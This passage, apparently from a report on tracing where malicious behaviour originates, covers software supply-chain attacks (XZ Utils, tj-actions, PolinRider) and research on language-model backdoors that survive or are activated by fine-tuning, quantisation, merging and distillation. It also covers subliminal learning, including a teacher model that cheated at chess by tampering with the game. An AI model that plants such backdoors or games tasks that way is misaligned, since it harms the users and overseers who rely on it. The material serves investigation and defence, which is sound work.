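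These duties rarely extend to people who adapt existing models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less, and averaging weights involves no training. The stranger who merged Alder and Birch would therefore probably have had no duty under the AI Act to record either parent.

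## Routes that software records leave out

A *missing link* is a real route of derivation or influence that the dependency record does not show. Even an accurate record can have missing links, and they can make a careful search stop too early. In the ten-commit example, git bisect traced the password routine to commit 7 of the networking library. But suppose the programmer who made commit 7 had pasted in another project's file, which already contained the routine. Git doesn't record where pasted text came from, so the other project would not have been in the candidate set, and anyone else who copied the file would still be at risk.

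Software records also omit links when release files differ from the source code, when build tools add their own content, and when attackers use stolen credentials to move between projects.

### Copied code

Programmers often copy files from another project, or bundle a whole library with their own code, instead of declaring a dependency. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies in World of Code, a research archive of open-source projects. In a random 0.1% of commits, it found 690,500 cases where a commit added a file that already existed in another project. Only 4.25% of these cases included any pointer to the source, and only 1.97% identified the version. For bundled libraries, the figures were about 10% and 2%.

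The overall figures slightly understate the share of events with a pointer, because nearly 29% of the events were generated files or accidental matches. Excluding those and the unclear cases raises the share to about 5.5%.

Security tools that check only declared dependencies miss code that was copied in without being declared. One example from He and colleagues is PointCloudLibrary, which contained code copied from the compression library zlib. A known flaw stayed unpatched in the copy for nearly nine years. A malicious routine could also spread through undeclared copies.

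Investigators can find exact copies by comparing hashes. A file's hash depends only on its contents, so identical copies have the same hash even if they have different names or are in different projects. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, stores each distinct file once and held 28 billion files by March 2026 (Software Heritage, 2026). Its co-founder Zacchiroli (2026) reported over 420 million projects and about a trillion links among files, directories, commits and projects.

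Software Heritage also maintains a provenance index, which lists the commits that contain each file and the projects that contain each commit. An investigator with a suspicious file can use it to find other archived projects that contain the same file.

Such an index is hard to build because the same files recur in so many commits. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, calculated that listing every file in every commit would have taken 8.5 trillion entries in February 2018, when the archive held 4 billion files. Their more compact design works because most directories stay the same from one commit to the next. The index lists an unchanged directory's files once, then adds a single entry for each further commit that contains the directory. In a test on 38.2 million commits, this reduced the number of entries by a factor of 34.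 They estimated that the full index would fit on about $4,000 worth of disks.

Since then, the archive has grown about sevenfold in files and tenfold in links. A larger archive needs more storage, but looking up one hash in a sorted index takes only slightly longer when the index is ten times larger.

The earliest copy in the index may not be the original. According to Software Heritage's *swh-provenance* (2025), the service looks for a project containing the oldest commit with the file, judged by the commit's date. The programmer's computer supplies that date, so an attacker can make a copy look older than the original. The archive also records when it visited each project, which an attacker can't backdate, but a visit shows only that the file existed by then. Software Heritage's *Provenance* documentation does not guarantee the quality of the results.

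He et al. tried to identify source projects more reliably by also considering each project's age, popularity and activity, and whether its owner's name resembled the commit author's. The method was right in 89.5% of 502 manually checked cases. Of the 53 errors, 25 occurred because the true source was missing from the archive, so better ranking could not have found it.

Exact matching fails once somebody edits the copy, because changing even one character gives the file a completely different hash that doesn't show how similar the two versions are. Other tools compare the code's structure or meaning. However, *VulCoCo* (2025), which introduces a tool for finding copies of vulnerable code, reports that existing tools frequently miss copies with the same meaning but a different structure. A similarity match also doesn't show which file came first.

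Forking a repository, which copies all of it, usually preserves its git history, making the link to the original much easier to recover. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) used Software Heritage's graph to follow known security flaws from 7,162 repositories into 2.2 million forks that might have inherited them. Broadly, a fork counted as affected if its history contained the commit that introduced the flaw but not the one that fixed it. Of the 195 cases checked by hand, 135 (69%) were real. The method misses fixes that a fork's maintainers wrote themselves, which may explain some of the false alarms.

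### Where the text came from and where it entered

Attackers also copy code from one malicious package to another. In *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected records of 24,356 malicious packages and grouped those with similar code. The largest groups contained 829 packages on PyPI and 827 on npm. Attackers usually changed the name from one package to the next, and edited about one line of code on average. Even an edit that small prevents an exact match, but a similarity search would probably still find the copies.

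Suppose the parcel company finds its password routine in a malicious package that npm removed two years ago. The company now knows where the routine appeared earlier, but not how it got into version 3.4 of the networking library. The older package may have been the first to contain the routine, while the commit that brought it into the company's software, which the company needs to find to remove it, may have been made much later.

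The match wouldn't identify the attacker either. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether similar packages came from the same author or from imitators. They also could not obtain the code of 10,424 of the packages, mostly because registries had already removed them. The earliest copy of a piece of malicious text may therefore no longer be available to compare.

### Release files that differ from the source

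People who publish a release can include something that isn't in the public source code. The XZ Utils backdoor reached users this way in early 2024. Many projects distribute source code in tarballs, archive files that often contain generated build scripts as well as the files in git. Tarballs therefore commonly differ from the repository, and a difference may not look suspicious.

Andres Freund, a programmer but not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of the Linux distribution Debian were using too much processor time. SSH is the standard way to control another computer remotely. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He compared processor activity with the backdoor active and inactive, and traced the delay to liblzma, the library in XZ Utils.

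The malicious line was in a build script in the tarballs that the XZ project itself had published, although Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package. The line was missing from the project's git repository, but it ran instructions hidden in two compressed files that were there, supposedly for testing. Freund found the commit that had added those files. He published his findings on 29 March, about a month after version 5.6.0 and 20 days after 5.6.1, according to the release dates in Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

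The backdoor therefore entered in two places, and neither part worked alone. If an investigator had bisected the git history by building and running each commit, every commit would have seemed clean, because the line that opened the hidden files was only in the tarballs. Even a build from the tarball could have seemed clean, because the script added the backdoor only on certain Linux systems, and only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux software. Freund thought this last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

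The route from XZ to SSH was also easy to miss, because an investigator who read only OpenSSH's original list of dependencies would not have found XZ. OpenSSH, which handled the logins, doesn't use XZ's library, liblzma, directly. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages services on Linux, and systemd's library uses liblzma.

Soon after Freund's report, GitHub disabled the XZ repository, which broke his links to the malicious commits. The next day, Patrakov (2024) replied on the same mailing list with links to a surviving mirror. Liguori (2024) argued that older tarballs were also suspect, because the attacker evidently had the release signing key and could have replaced them. That would enlarge the candidate set, but anyone who had independently stored a copy of an older tarball could check whether the published file had changed.

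### A compiler that infects its successors

In the XZ case, the malicious parts were in files that Freund could read. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code.

Thompson's argument depends on the fact that many compilers are written in the language they compile. Their maintainers use the existing compiler to build the next one. Suppose an attacker gets access to the computer where this happens:

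1. The attacker adds two rules to a private copy of the compiler's source code. The first rule adds a secret password whenever the compiler builds a login program. The second adds both rules whenever the compiler builds a compiler.
2. The attacker compiles this source code and replaces the maintainers' compiler with the infected result.
3. The attacker deletes the private copy. The public source code has never contained either rule.
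4. The maintainers use the infected compiler to build the next version from clean source code. The second rule adds both rules to the new compiler.

Step 4 repeats with every new version. Someone could read every commit in the history of the compiler and the login program without finding the attack.

Bisection would not help either, because the result would depend only on which compiler the investigator used. If the investigator built every commit of the login program with the infected compiler, every build would contain the secret password, and the search would end at the oldest commit. With a clean compiler, every build would be clean.

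In a derivation graph, each new compiler has two parents, its source code and the previous compiler. The infection passes from one compiled compiler to the next. If somebody has kept the old compilers, an investigator can look for the first infected one. Otherwise, the origin may no longer exist in a testable form.

*Diverse double-compiling*, which David A. Wheeler described in a 2005 paper, can show whether a compiler contains anything that its source code doesn't. The investigator needs the suspect compiler, A, its source code, S, and an unrelated compiler, T. The investigator first uses T to compile S. The result should behave like A, although its machine code will differ because T translates programs differently. The investigator then uses this new compiler to compile S again. If A contains nothing beyond what S specifies and its maintainers built it with itself, the second result should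 match A exactly, but the two will differ if A contains Thompson's rules.

The method assumes that T doesn't contain the same attack, that compiling the same code always gives the same result, and that the investigator has the exact source code and settings used for A. T can have other flaws, provided they don't affect how it compiles S. A match rules out hidden additions from every earlier compiler, even those nobody kept. But it shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to check S for malicious code. A mismatch doesn't show when the infection began.

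Another solution is to avoid starting from a large compiled program. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could build its software starting from a 357-byte program, which is small enough for a person to check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, until the chain reaches GCC, a standard compiler. Every later tool in the chain has readable source code, so Thompson's rules would have to appear in some file an investigator could examine.

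Anyone who relies on a build of this kind still has to trust the processor and the operating system that run the first steps. Guix also relied on an existing program to run the build steps. The source code is available for inspection, but there is far too much of it for one person to read.

### The tj-actions attack

Stolen credentials can connect projects that have no code in common. In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made step for GitHub's build service that lists the files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it. On 14 March, the security company StepSecurity noticed suspicious behavior. The compromised step was copying passwords and access tokens from the build machine's memory into the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

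Gil, Hahami and colleagues published their first findings in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* on 20 March and traced the attack back to its beginning in an update on 2 April. The table runs from the discovery back to the first theft.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025, 16:57 | The attacker made every version tag of changed-files point to a malicious commit | The tags and the commit |
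| 14 March, 15:10 | A build at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ran an earlier malicious version written specifically for it | Coinbase's build logs and the commit |
| 11 March, 18:42 to 20:31 | The v1 tag of reviewdog/action-setup pointed to malicious code, which stole a token for changed-files | reviewdog's logs and commits from a deleted fork |
| 11 March, 10:50 to 10:52 | A new account joined the SpotBugs project and stole a reviewdog maintainer's token | The invitation, an activity log and a surviving commit |
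| 6 December 2024, 02:39 | A malicious pull request stole a SpotBugs maintainer's token | The pull request and the maintainer's confirmation |

The researcher Adnan Khan suggested the link to reviewdog on 16 March. The build for changed-files used another tj-actions tool, which used reviewdog/action-setup. The projects' build files recorded this dependency, but a list of the code inside changed-files would not include it. On 19 March, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an official US alert, added that the reviewdog compromise had "potentially enabled" the compromise of changed-files.

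The attacker had made the reviewdog step hard to see. A git tag is a movable name for a commit, and v1 pointed to the malicious code for less than two hours before somebody moved it back to the clean code. Anyone who looked up v1 the next day would have found nothing wrong. GitHub doesn't record tag changes in the audit logs of organisations on its free plan, and the account that had prepared the malicious commits had disappeared. But the commits were still reachable through the original repository, because of the same GitHub feature that the TanStack attacker later exploited.

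According to the update of 2 April, the attacker was able to change reviewdog's tag because of an access token stored in the repository of SpotBugs, a tool for finding bugs in Java programs. The token belonged to a reviewdog maintainer who also worked on SpotBugs, and it gave access to both projects. The attack could therefore spread from SpotBugs to reviewdog without any SpotBugs code entering reviewdog. Before the update, reviewdog's maintainer had agreed that the attacker might have used the edit permission that the project automatically gave contributors.

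The attacker used a new account, jurkaofavak, to steal the token. They added a branch containing a malicious build script to the SpotBugs repository and deleted the branch within one second, but by then the build had started. The script collected all the repository's stored credentials, encrypted them and saved them where the attacker could download them. The commit survived, as did the activity log showing that the branch had briefly existed.

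jurkaofavak had needed an invitation to join SpotBugs, and it came from the account of another SpotBugs maintainer. On 28 November 2024, this maintainer had put a personal access token into a build script in a related repository, sonar-findbugs, to get around a technical problem. Eight days later, an outsider used a pull request to exploit that script and steal the token. The maintainer confirmed to Gil and colleagues that the same token was later used to send the invitation.

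The attack came to light 98 days after the first theft, and investigators published the full route back to that theft 19 days later. They still don't know why the attacker waited three months before using the first token. Gil and colleagues suggest the attacker may have been waiting for a valuable target to start using changed-files, which the Coinbase project did on 7 March.

Strictly speaking, the malicious code in changed-files originated in the attacker's commits to that project, and investigators could have removed it without learning anything about SpotBugs. The rest of the trace concerned how the attacker gained access, which mattered because the stolen tokens could give access to other projects. The SpotBugs maintainer did not replace the first stolen token until GitHub reported the suspicious activity on 21 March, a week after the discovery.

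Counting the repositories that used changed-files would have greatly overstated the number of victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reported that the attack affected 218 of them, less than 1%.

### When attacks spread themselves

The tj-actions attacker took several days to move through a handful of projects. Malware that uses stolen credentials automatically, like Mini Shai-Hulud, can create new routes much faster. Suppose an infected repository has five maintainers, each of whom can edit ten other repositories. The malware could have come from any of those 50, even if none of them shares any code with it. If each of the 50 has just as many connections, with no overlap, the malware could have been in any of 2,500 repositories one step earlier.

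Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, report that worms and chains of compromises made open-source attacks much larger in 2025 and early 2026. AI software was among the targets. In early 2026, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build system of LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, to publish a backdoored release. The release stole cloud credentials and SSH keys, either of which could give attackers a route into an unrelated project.

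PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, shows how hard it can be to find where such an attack began. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes several ways the attackers gain access: they give job applicants infected programming exercises, take over package maintainers' accounts, and use GitHub tokens stolen from developers' computers to add malicious commits to any repository those developers can edit. In November 2026, the security company SafeDep reported finding one of the campaign's loaders in 375 public repositories belonging to 260 accounts.

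The loader gets its instructions from transactions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The attackers can therefore change what an infected repository does without adding a commit, so the change won't appear in its git history.

The campaign also rewrites git histories, and someone who sees only the rewritten history has no older hashes to compare it with. Bisection could then lead to an old commit that was harmless when its author wrote it. An earlier copy of the repository, such as one from Software Heritage, would reveal the substitution.

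The Hacker News reported on 26 November 2026 that PolinRider might have started as early as February 2025. Investigators were still revising their estimate of when the campaign began some 21 months after that possible start.

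## Whether malicious behaviour passes from one model to the next

Binary search through a model's history assumes that each model inherits malicious behaviour from the one before it. If the behaviour disappears along the way, the search can mislead an investigator even when the history is complete. Malicious code in a software package normally stays there until somebody edits or deletes it. But most ways of deriving a model change its weights, and the person changing them doesn't know which ones produce a backdoor.

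*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that a parent model's vulnerabilities spread to its children but not the other way round. It cites evidence that adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) work better on a base model's fine-tuned descendants when tailored to that base model than when tailored to an unrelated one. But those prompts exploit general weaknesses that nobody planted. A backdoor is a much narrower behaviour, and whether it survives depends on how the child was derived from its parent.

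### Fine-tuning

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a model read code containing a certain comment, it tried to upload a file of credentials to an outside server. At first the attack succeeded every time. The team then fine-tuned the models on harmless programming work, as a company adapting a downloaded model would, and the success rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving programming problems, left the rates almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%.

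When the team put the comment at the first possible place in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase could be due to chance, since there were only 100 test cases.

A weakened backdoor is easy to miss, even for someone who knows the trigger. If the trigger works 7% of the time, a tester who tries it on ten tasks has a 48% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need 42 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once, or 14 tasks if the trigger worked 20% of the time.

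Other experiments also found that ordinary backdoors partly survived fine-tuning. *BadNets*, a 2017 study of image classifiers, introduced a simple trigger that researchers still use for comparison. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the effectiveness of a backdoor of this kind fell from 100% to 70% after one round of clean training on the task it targeted. After several rounds, standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used prompt length as the trigger, and the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles almost as well as one fine-tuned from a clean parent (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

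Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened version still worked 74% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues' version kept over 99% of its effect. The survival rate depends partly on how much effort the attacker put into the backdoor, so an investigator can't apply one standard rate to fine-tuning.

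### Adapters and the evidence from real model families

An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so it should disturb a backdoor less than full fine-tuning does. The best evidence from models that people use is indirect. Chen and colleagues compared 105 pairs of popular parent and child models on Hugging Face. They measured hallucination (summaries that the source text doesn't support), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model processes). None of these is a planted backdoor, so the comparison shows how derivation changes general weaknesses but not whether a trigger survives.

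In the 16 adapter pairs, the typical child behaved almost the same as its parent. The median change was zero for hallucination and prompt injection, and a fall of 4 percentage points for jailbreaks. Full fine-tuning had much larger effects. In 19 pairs, the success rate of prompt injection rose by 16 to 36 points, with a median of 22. Chen and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning amplifies risks, but only prompt injection rose consistently. The median hallucination rate fell by 6 points, and changes in the jailbreak rate ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 36.

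In the eight merges that Chen and colleagues tested, the merged model usually resembled either its safest or its riskiest parent on a given measure, and was rarely close to the parents' average. A test of the merged model is therefore a poor guide to any one parent. Models quantised to 8 or 4 bits per weight mostly kept their parents' risks. At 2 bits, jailbreak rates often dropped suddenly, although Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the rates rise. This part of the study covered only four model families, and the drops were clearest in the two smallest models.

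An adapter can also be the origin. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter made with LoRA, the most common method. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and many users combine them with a base model after only a quick check. If the adapter is still a separate file, an investigator can run the base model without it, and if the misbehaviour continues, the base model is a carrier.

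### Quantisation and merging

Ordinary backdoors often survive mild quantisation. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor in an image classifier worked 94.9% of the time at full precision and more than 90% at 8 bits.

Results at 4 bits vary more. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested backdoors that AI agents had planted by editing the weights of models that take both images and text. In one content-moderation model, the backdoor worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits. In the other edited moderation models, quantisation removed the backdoor but also ruined the model, and one of them labelled every input as safe. Finding no backdoor in a ruined model is no evidence about its parent, so a tester should first check that the model still does its job.

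*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that rounding to 4 bits eliminated the exact malicious output in every case it scored. But only three of the six models in its main comparison had produced that output before rounding, and the rounding was simpler than what standard quantisation tools do.

Attackers can also make a backdoor that stays dormant until somebody transforms the model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave normally as released but misbehave after quantisation, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights). They tried 13 transformations on four language models with three kinds of misbehaviour. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the transformed model misbehaved at least 20% of the time.

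One backdoor made a model answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a certain phrase. In Llama-3.1-8B, the phrase never triggered the backdoor before quantisation or merging. It did so 78% to 96% of the time after five kinds of 4-bit quantisation, and 94% to 97% of the time after merging with a safe model by three methods.

Giving the attacked model less weight in a merge did not reduce the misbehaviour. In a related test, where the misbehaviour was mentioning McDonald's, a merged model did so every time when the attacked model had a weight of 20%, but only 61% of the time at 80%. The drop at the higher weight makes sense because a merge with a weight of 100% would be the attacked model itself, which behaves normally.

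Different transformations can have different effects on the same dormant backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to activate when the model is merged. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples left it almost completely inactive, with an activation rate of 0.83%. Quantisation to 8 bits activated it in 91.67% of triggered prompts, but also in 72.5% of prompts without the trigger. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that two quantisation methods with the same number of bits can give different results, so testing another 4-bit copy cannot replace testing the copy that misbehaved.

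A dormant backdoor doesn't break inheritance in the strict sense. The released model is already a carrier, but an ordinary test finds nothing.

### Distillation

Distillation is the least reliable route for a backdoor, because the student copies no weights. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six models with well-known kinds of backdoor, including one based on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which backdoors survived safety training. The triggers made the teachers comply with harmful requests between 10% and 93% of the time. All six students stayed below 6%, close to their rates without a trigger, probably because the triggers hardly ever appeared in the training prompts. When De Muri and colleagues built triggers from words that are common individually but rare together, up to about 60% of attacks worked on the students.

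*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a similar trigger to compare two ways of training a student. One used only the teacher's written answers, and the other used the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain much more information. The backdoor made the teachers refuse harmless requests, and the training prompts were ordinary instructions.

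| Teacher and its refusal rate | Student | Student trained on written answers | Student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 99% | Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 99% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B, 100% | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B, 100% | Gemma-2B | 0% | 56.5% |

A clean student is therefore very weak evidence that its teacher is clean, especially if the student learned from written answers. If a student does have a backdoor, a teacher behind a service that returned only text is a less likely source than one whose service also returned probabilities.

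### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through data that has no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. This student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

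*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a copy of the same model to produce those numbers shifts the copy's activity in nearly the same direction, so it acquires the same preference for owls. A model with a different base represents owls differently, so training on the numbers doesn't have the same effect.

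Dubiński and colleagues showed that more dangerous traits can pass this way. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number lists that contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, they trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

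Mansurov and colleagues also tried to pass their refusal backdoor through number lists, with much less success. Refusal rates reached 2% for students trained on the numbers alone and 9% for students trained on probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their backdoor students on probabilities in their main experiment, but used different triggers, models and training settings.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later found that the effect depended on adapter size, disappeared with full fine-tuning and did not occur in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals under the system prompt used in training, but in only 19.9% under a ChatGPT prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A tester who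 uses a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait the student has inherited.

The test may also need to cover more than the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also picked up preferences for similar animals, cities or colours. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on number lists changed how a model represented unrelated images.

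Subliminal learning means that reading a dataset can't show it is safe, because the model that wrote the data may be the source of the malicious behaviour. This kind of transfer needs the teacher and student to share a base, so a teacher from another family is an unlikely source of a trait that arrived through unrelated data. Ordinary distillation remains a possible route without a shared base, since De Muri and colleagues' backdoors passed from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a separate 3-billion-parameter one.

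### When the origin is not a single step

The XZ Utils backdoor needed both the hidden files in git and a line in the release archive. Malicious behaviour in a model can also come from two sources combined. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that each one refused most harmful requests but the model made by merging them did not. The merged models complied with 71.9% to 85.4% of 520 harmful requests, depending on the model family, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% when the unaltered versions were merged.

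The altered parents behaved worse than the paper suggests. The alteration raised one Llama 2 parent's rate of compliance with the requests from 3.1% to 26.3%, and one Llama 3 parent's rate from 1.0% to 23.3%. An investigator who had the original versions could have noticed the difference.

In that attack, someone had tampered with both parent models. Other attacks rely partly on a step that the attacker has not tampered with. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a malicious adapter that takes effect only when the user has quantised the base model. The attacker changes neither the base model nor the quantisation method.

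In the hardest case, harmless data activates poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same Qwen model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German in 72% of conversations that mentioned Michael and in none that didn't.

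Extra training did not explain the result. Repeating the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of training steps had no effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate returned to zero.

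The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Adding 20,000 modern bird names to a poisoned dataset of 600 outdated ones raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from at most 10% to 71.9%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding correctly labelled images raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the student can link German to either one. Training favours the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation because the task isn't there. The clean examples show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves only the name. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that passes to the student:

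L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent training's tendency to keep the student close to the original model. They act like *a* extra examples of the task alone and *c* of the name alone, none of them showing the trait. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Adding unrelated clean data instead leaves the result at 3%. The formula doesn't explain every result. One Gemma model learned the backdoor from poisoned data alone once there were about 50,000 examples.

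There are at least four possible answers to the question of where such a backdoor originated.

| Possible origin | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the poisoned examples | It had the trait first | It answered everyone in German, so it had no trigger |
| The poisoned examples | They link the trait to the trigger, and the backdoor needs them | A model trained on them alone behaves normally |
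| The clean examples | The backdoor appears when someone adds them | They contain neither the trait nor the trigger, and similar examples could replace them |
| The training run that combined the two | It produced the first model with a working backdoor | The person who ran it may have done nothing wrong |

If the origin is the earliest artefact that fails a test, it is the model from the combined training run. The investigator can then identify which models to withdraw, but somebody else could still use the poisoned examples. Naming the poisoned examples as the origin is more useful for preventing a repeat. Naming the clean examples would be of little use because, although removing them would stop this backdoor, other clean data could activate it again.

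An investigator who suspects a dataset can test it by adding matching clean examples and training a model on the mixture. The clean examples must lack the trigger, so the test is easiest when the investigator already knows what the trigger is, as the parcel company does.

### What this does to a halving search

A clean result is weaker evidence when fine-tuning can weaken or remove a backdoor. Earlier, one clean model that a third company had fine-tuned from Alder seemed enough to clear Alder of causing the parcel company's refund problem. Suppose Alder had a 50% chance of being the origin, and its backdoor would respond to the trigger phrase only 7% of the time after fine-tuning. If the third company's model passes ten tests with the phrase, the probability that Alder is the origin falls only to 33%.

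If models don't always inherit malicious behaviour from the models they derive from, a clean result may rule out only the model tested. The model command-r-1-layer has 41 candidate origins in its history. If they formed a single line, six tests would be enough to find the origin with inheritance, but it could take 40 without it. Even then, if there is only one origin, a positive result limits the search to the tested model and its ancestors.

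A dormant backdoor can lead an investigator to the wrong model. Suppose seven full-precision models descend from one another in a line, and the eighth is a quantised copy of the seventh. An attacker put a dormant backdoor in model 2, and quantisation activated it in model 8. An investigator using binary search would test models 4, 6 and 7, find no malicious behaviour, and blame whoever quantised model 8.

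The investigator can solve this by quantising each candidate in the same way before testing it. Models 4 and 2 would then misbehave and model 1 would not, so three tests would correctly identify model 2. The same approach can work for merging if the investigator has the other parent model and the merge recipe.

When two parent models jointly cause malicious behaviour, the search ends at a merged model that misbehaves even though both parents pass their tests. If repeating the merge gives the same weights, the cause must be the two parents together, not the merge itself, as the usual rule would imply. The investigator can then replace one parent at a time with an earlier version and repeat the merge to find out when each parent acquired its contribution.

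When malicious behaviour comes from a combination of datasets, the cause is much harder to find, because testing each combination requires a separate training run. Rahman and colleagues linked one fine-tuned model to 116 datasets, which form 6,670 possible pairs.

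## Testing whether one model descends from another

Searching through a model's history requires knowing which models are linked, but most public models have no recorded parent. *modelDNA* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing weights, reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million models in July 2026. An investigator can sometimes find an unrecorded link by comparing two models directly.

The parcel company has only a stranger's claim that its downloaded model is a merge of Alder and Birch. If the model came from somewhere else, testing Alder and Birch for the refund phrase would waste time.

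Most comparisons show only whether two models, A and B, are related. Comparing A with B usually gives the same score as comparing B with A, and two fine-tunes of the same base are related even though neither descends from the other. A high score could therefore mean that A is the parent, that B is, or that neither is. Only ancestors belong in the candidate set, so the investigator needs separate evidence of which model came first.

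### Comparing outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only black-box access. To check whether a suspect model came from a candidate parent, the investigator takes four steps:

1. Choose up to about 3,000 short, random prompts whose next token is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
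2. Give each prompt to both models and record the most likely next token from each. The agreement rate is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
3. Measure the suspect's agreement with several control models, which have similar abilities to the candidate but can't be the suspect's ancestors.
4. Check whether the suspect agrees significantly more with the candidate than with every control.

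The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. A model may match its parent on most prompts after light fine-tuning but on far fewer after heavy fine-tuning, and unrelated models also agree on some prompts.

Suppose the downloaded model agrees with Alder on 34% of prompts and with the closest control on 31%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time with 1,000 prompts, but less than 1% of the time with 3,000. This probability is called a p-value, and the test normally requires it to be at most 5%.

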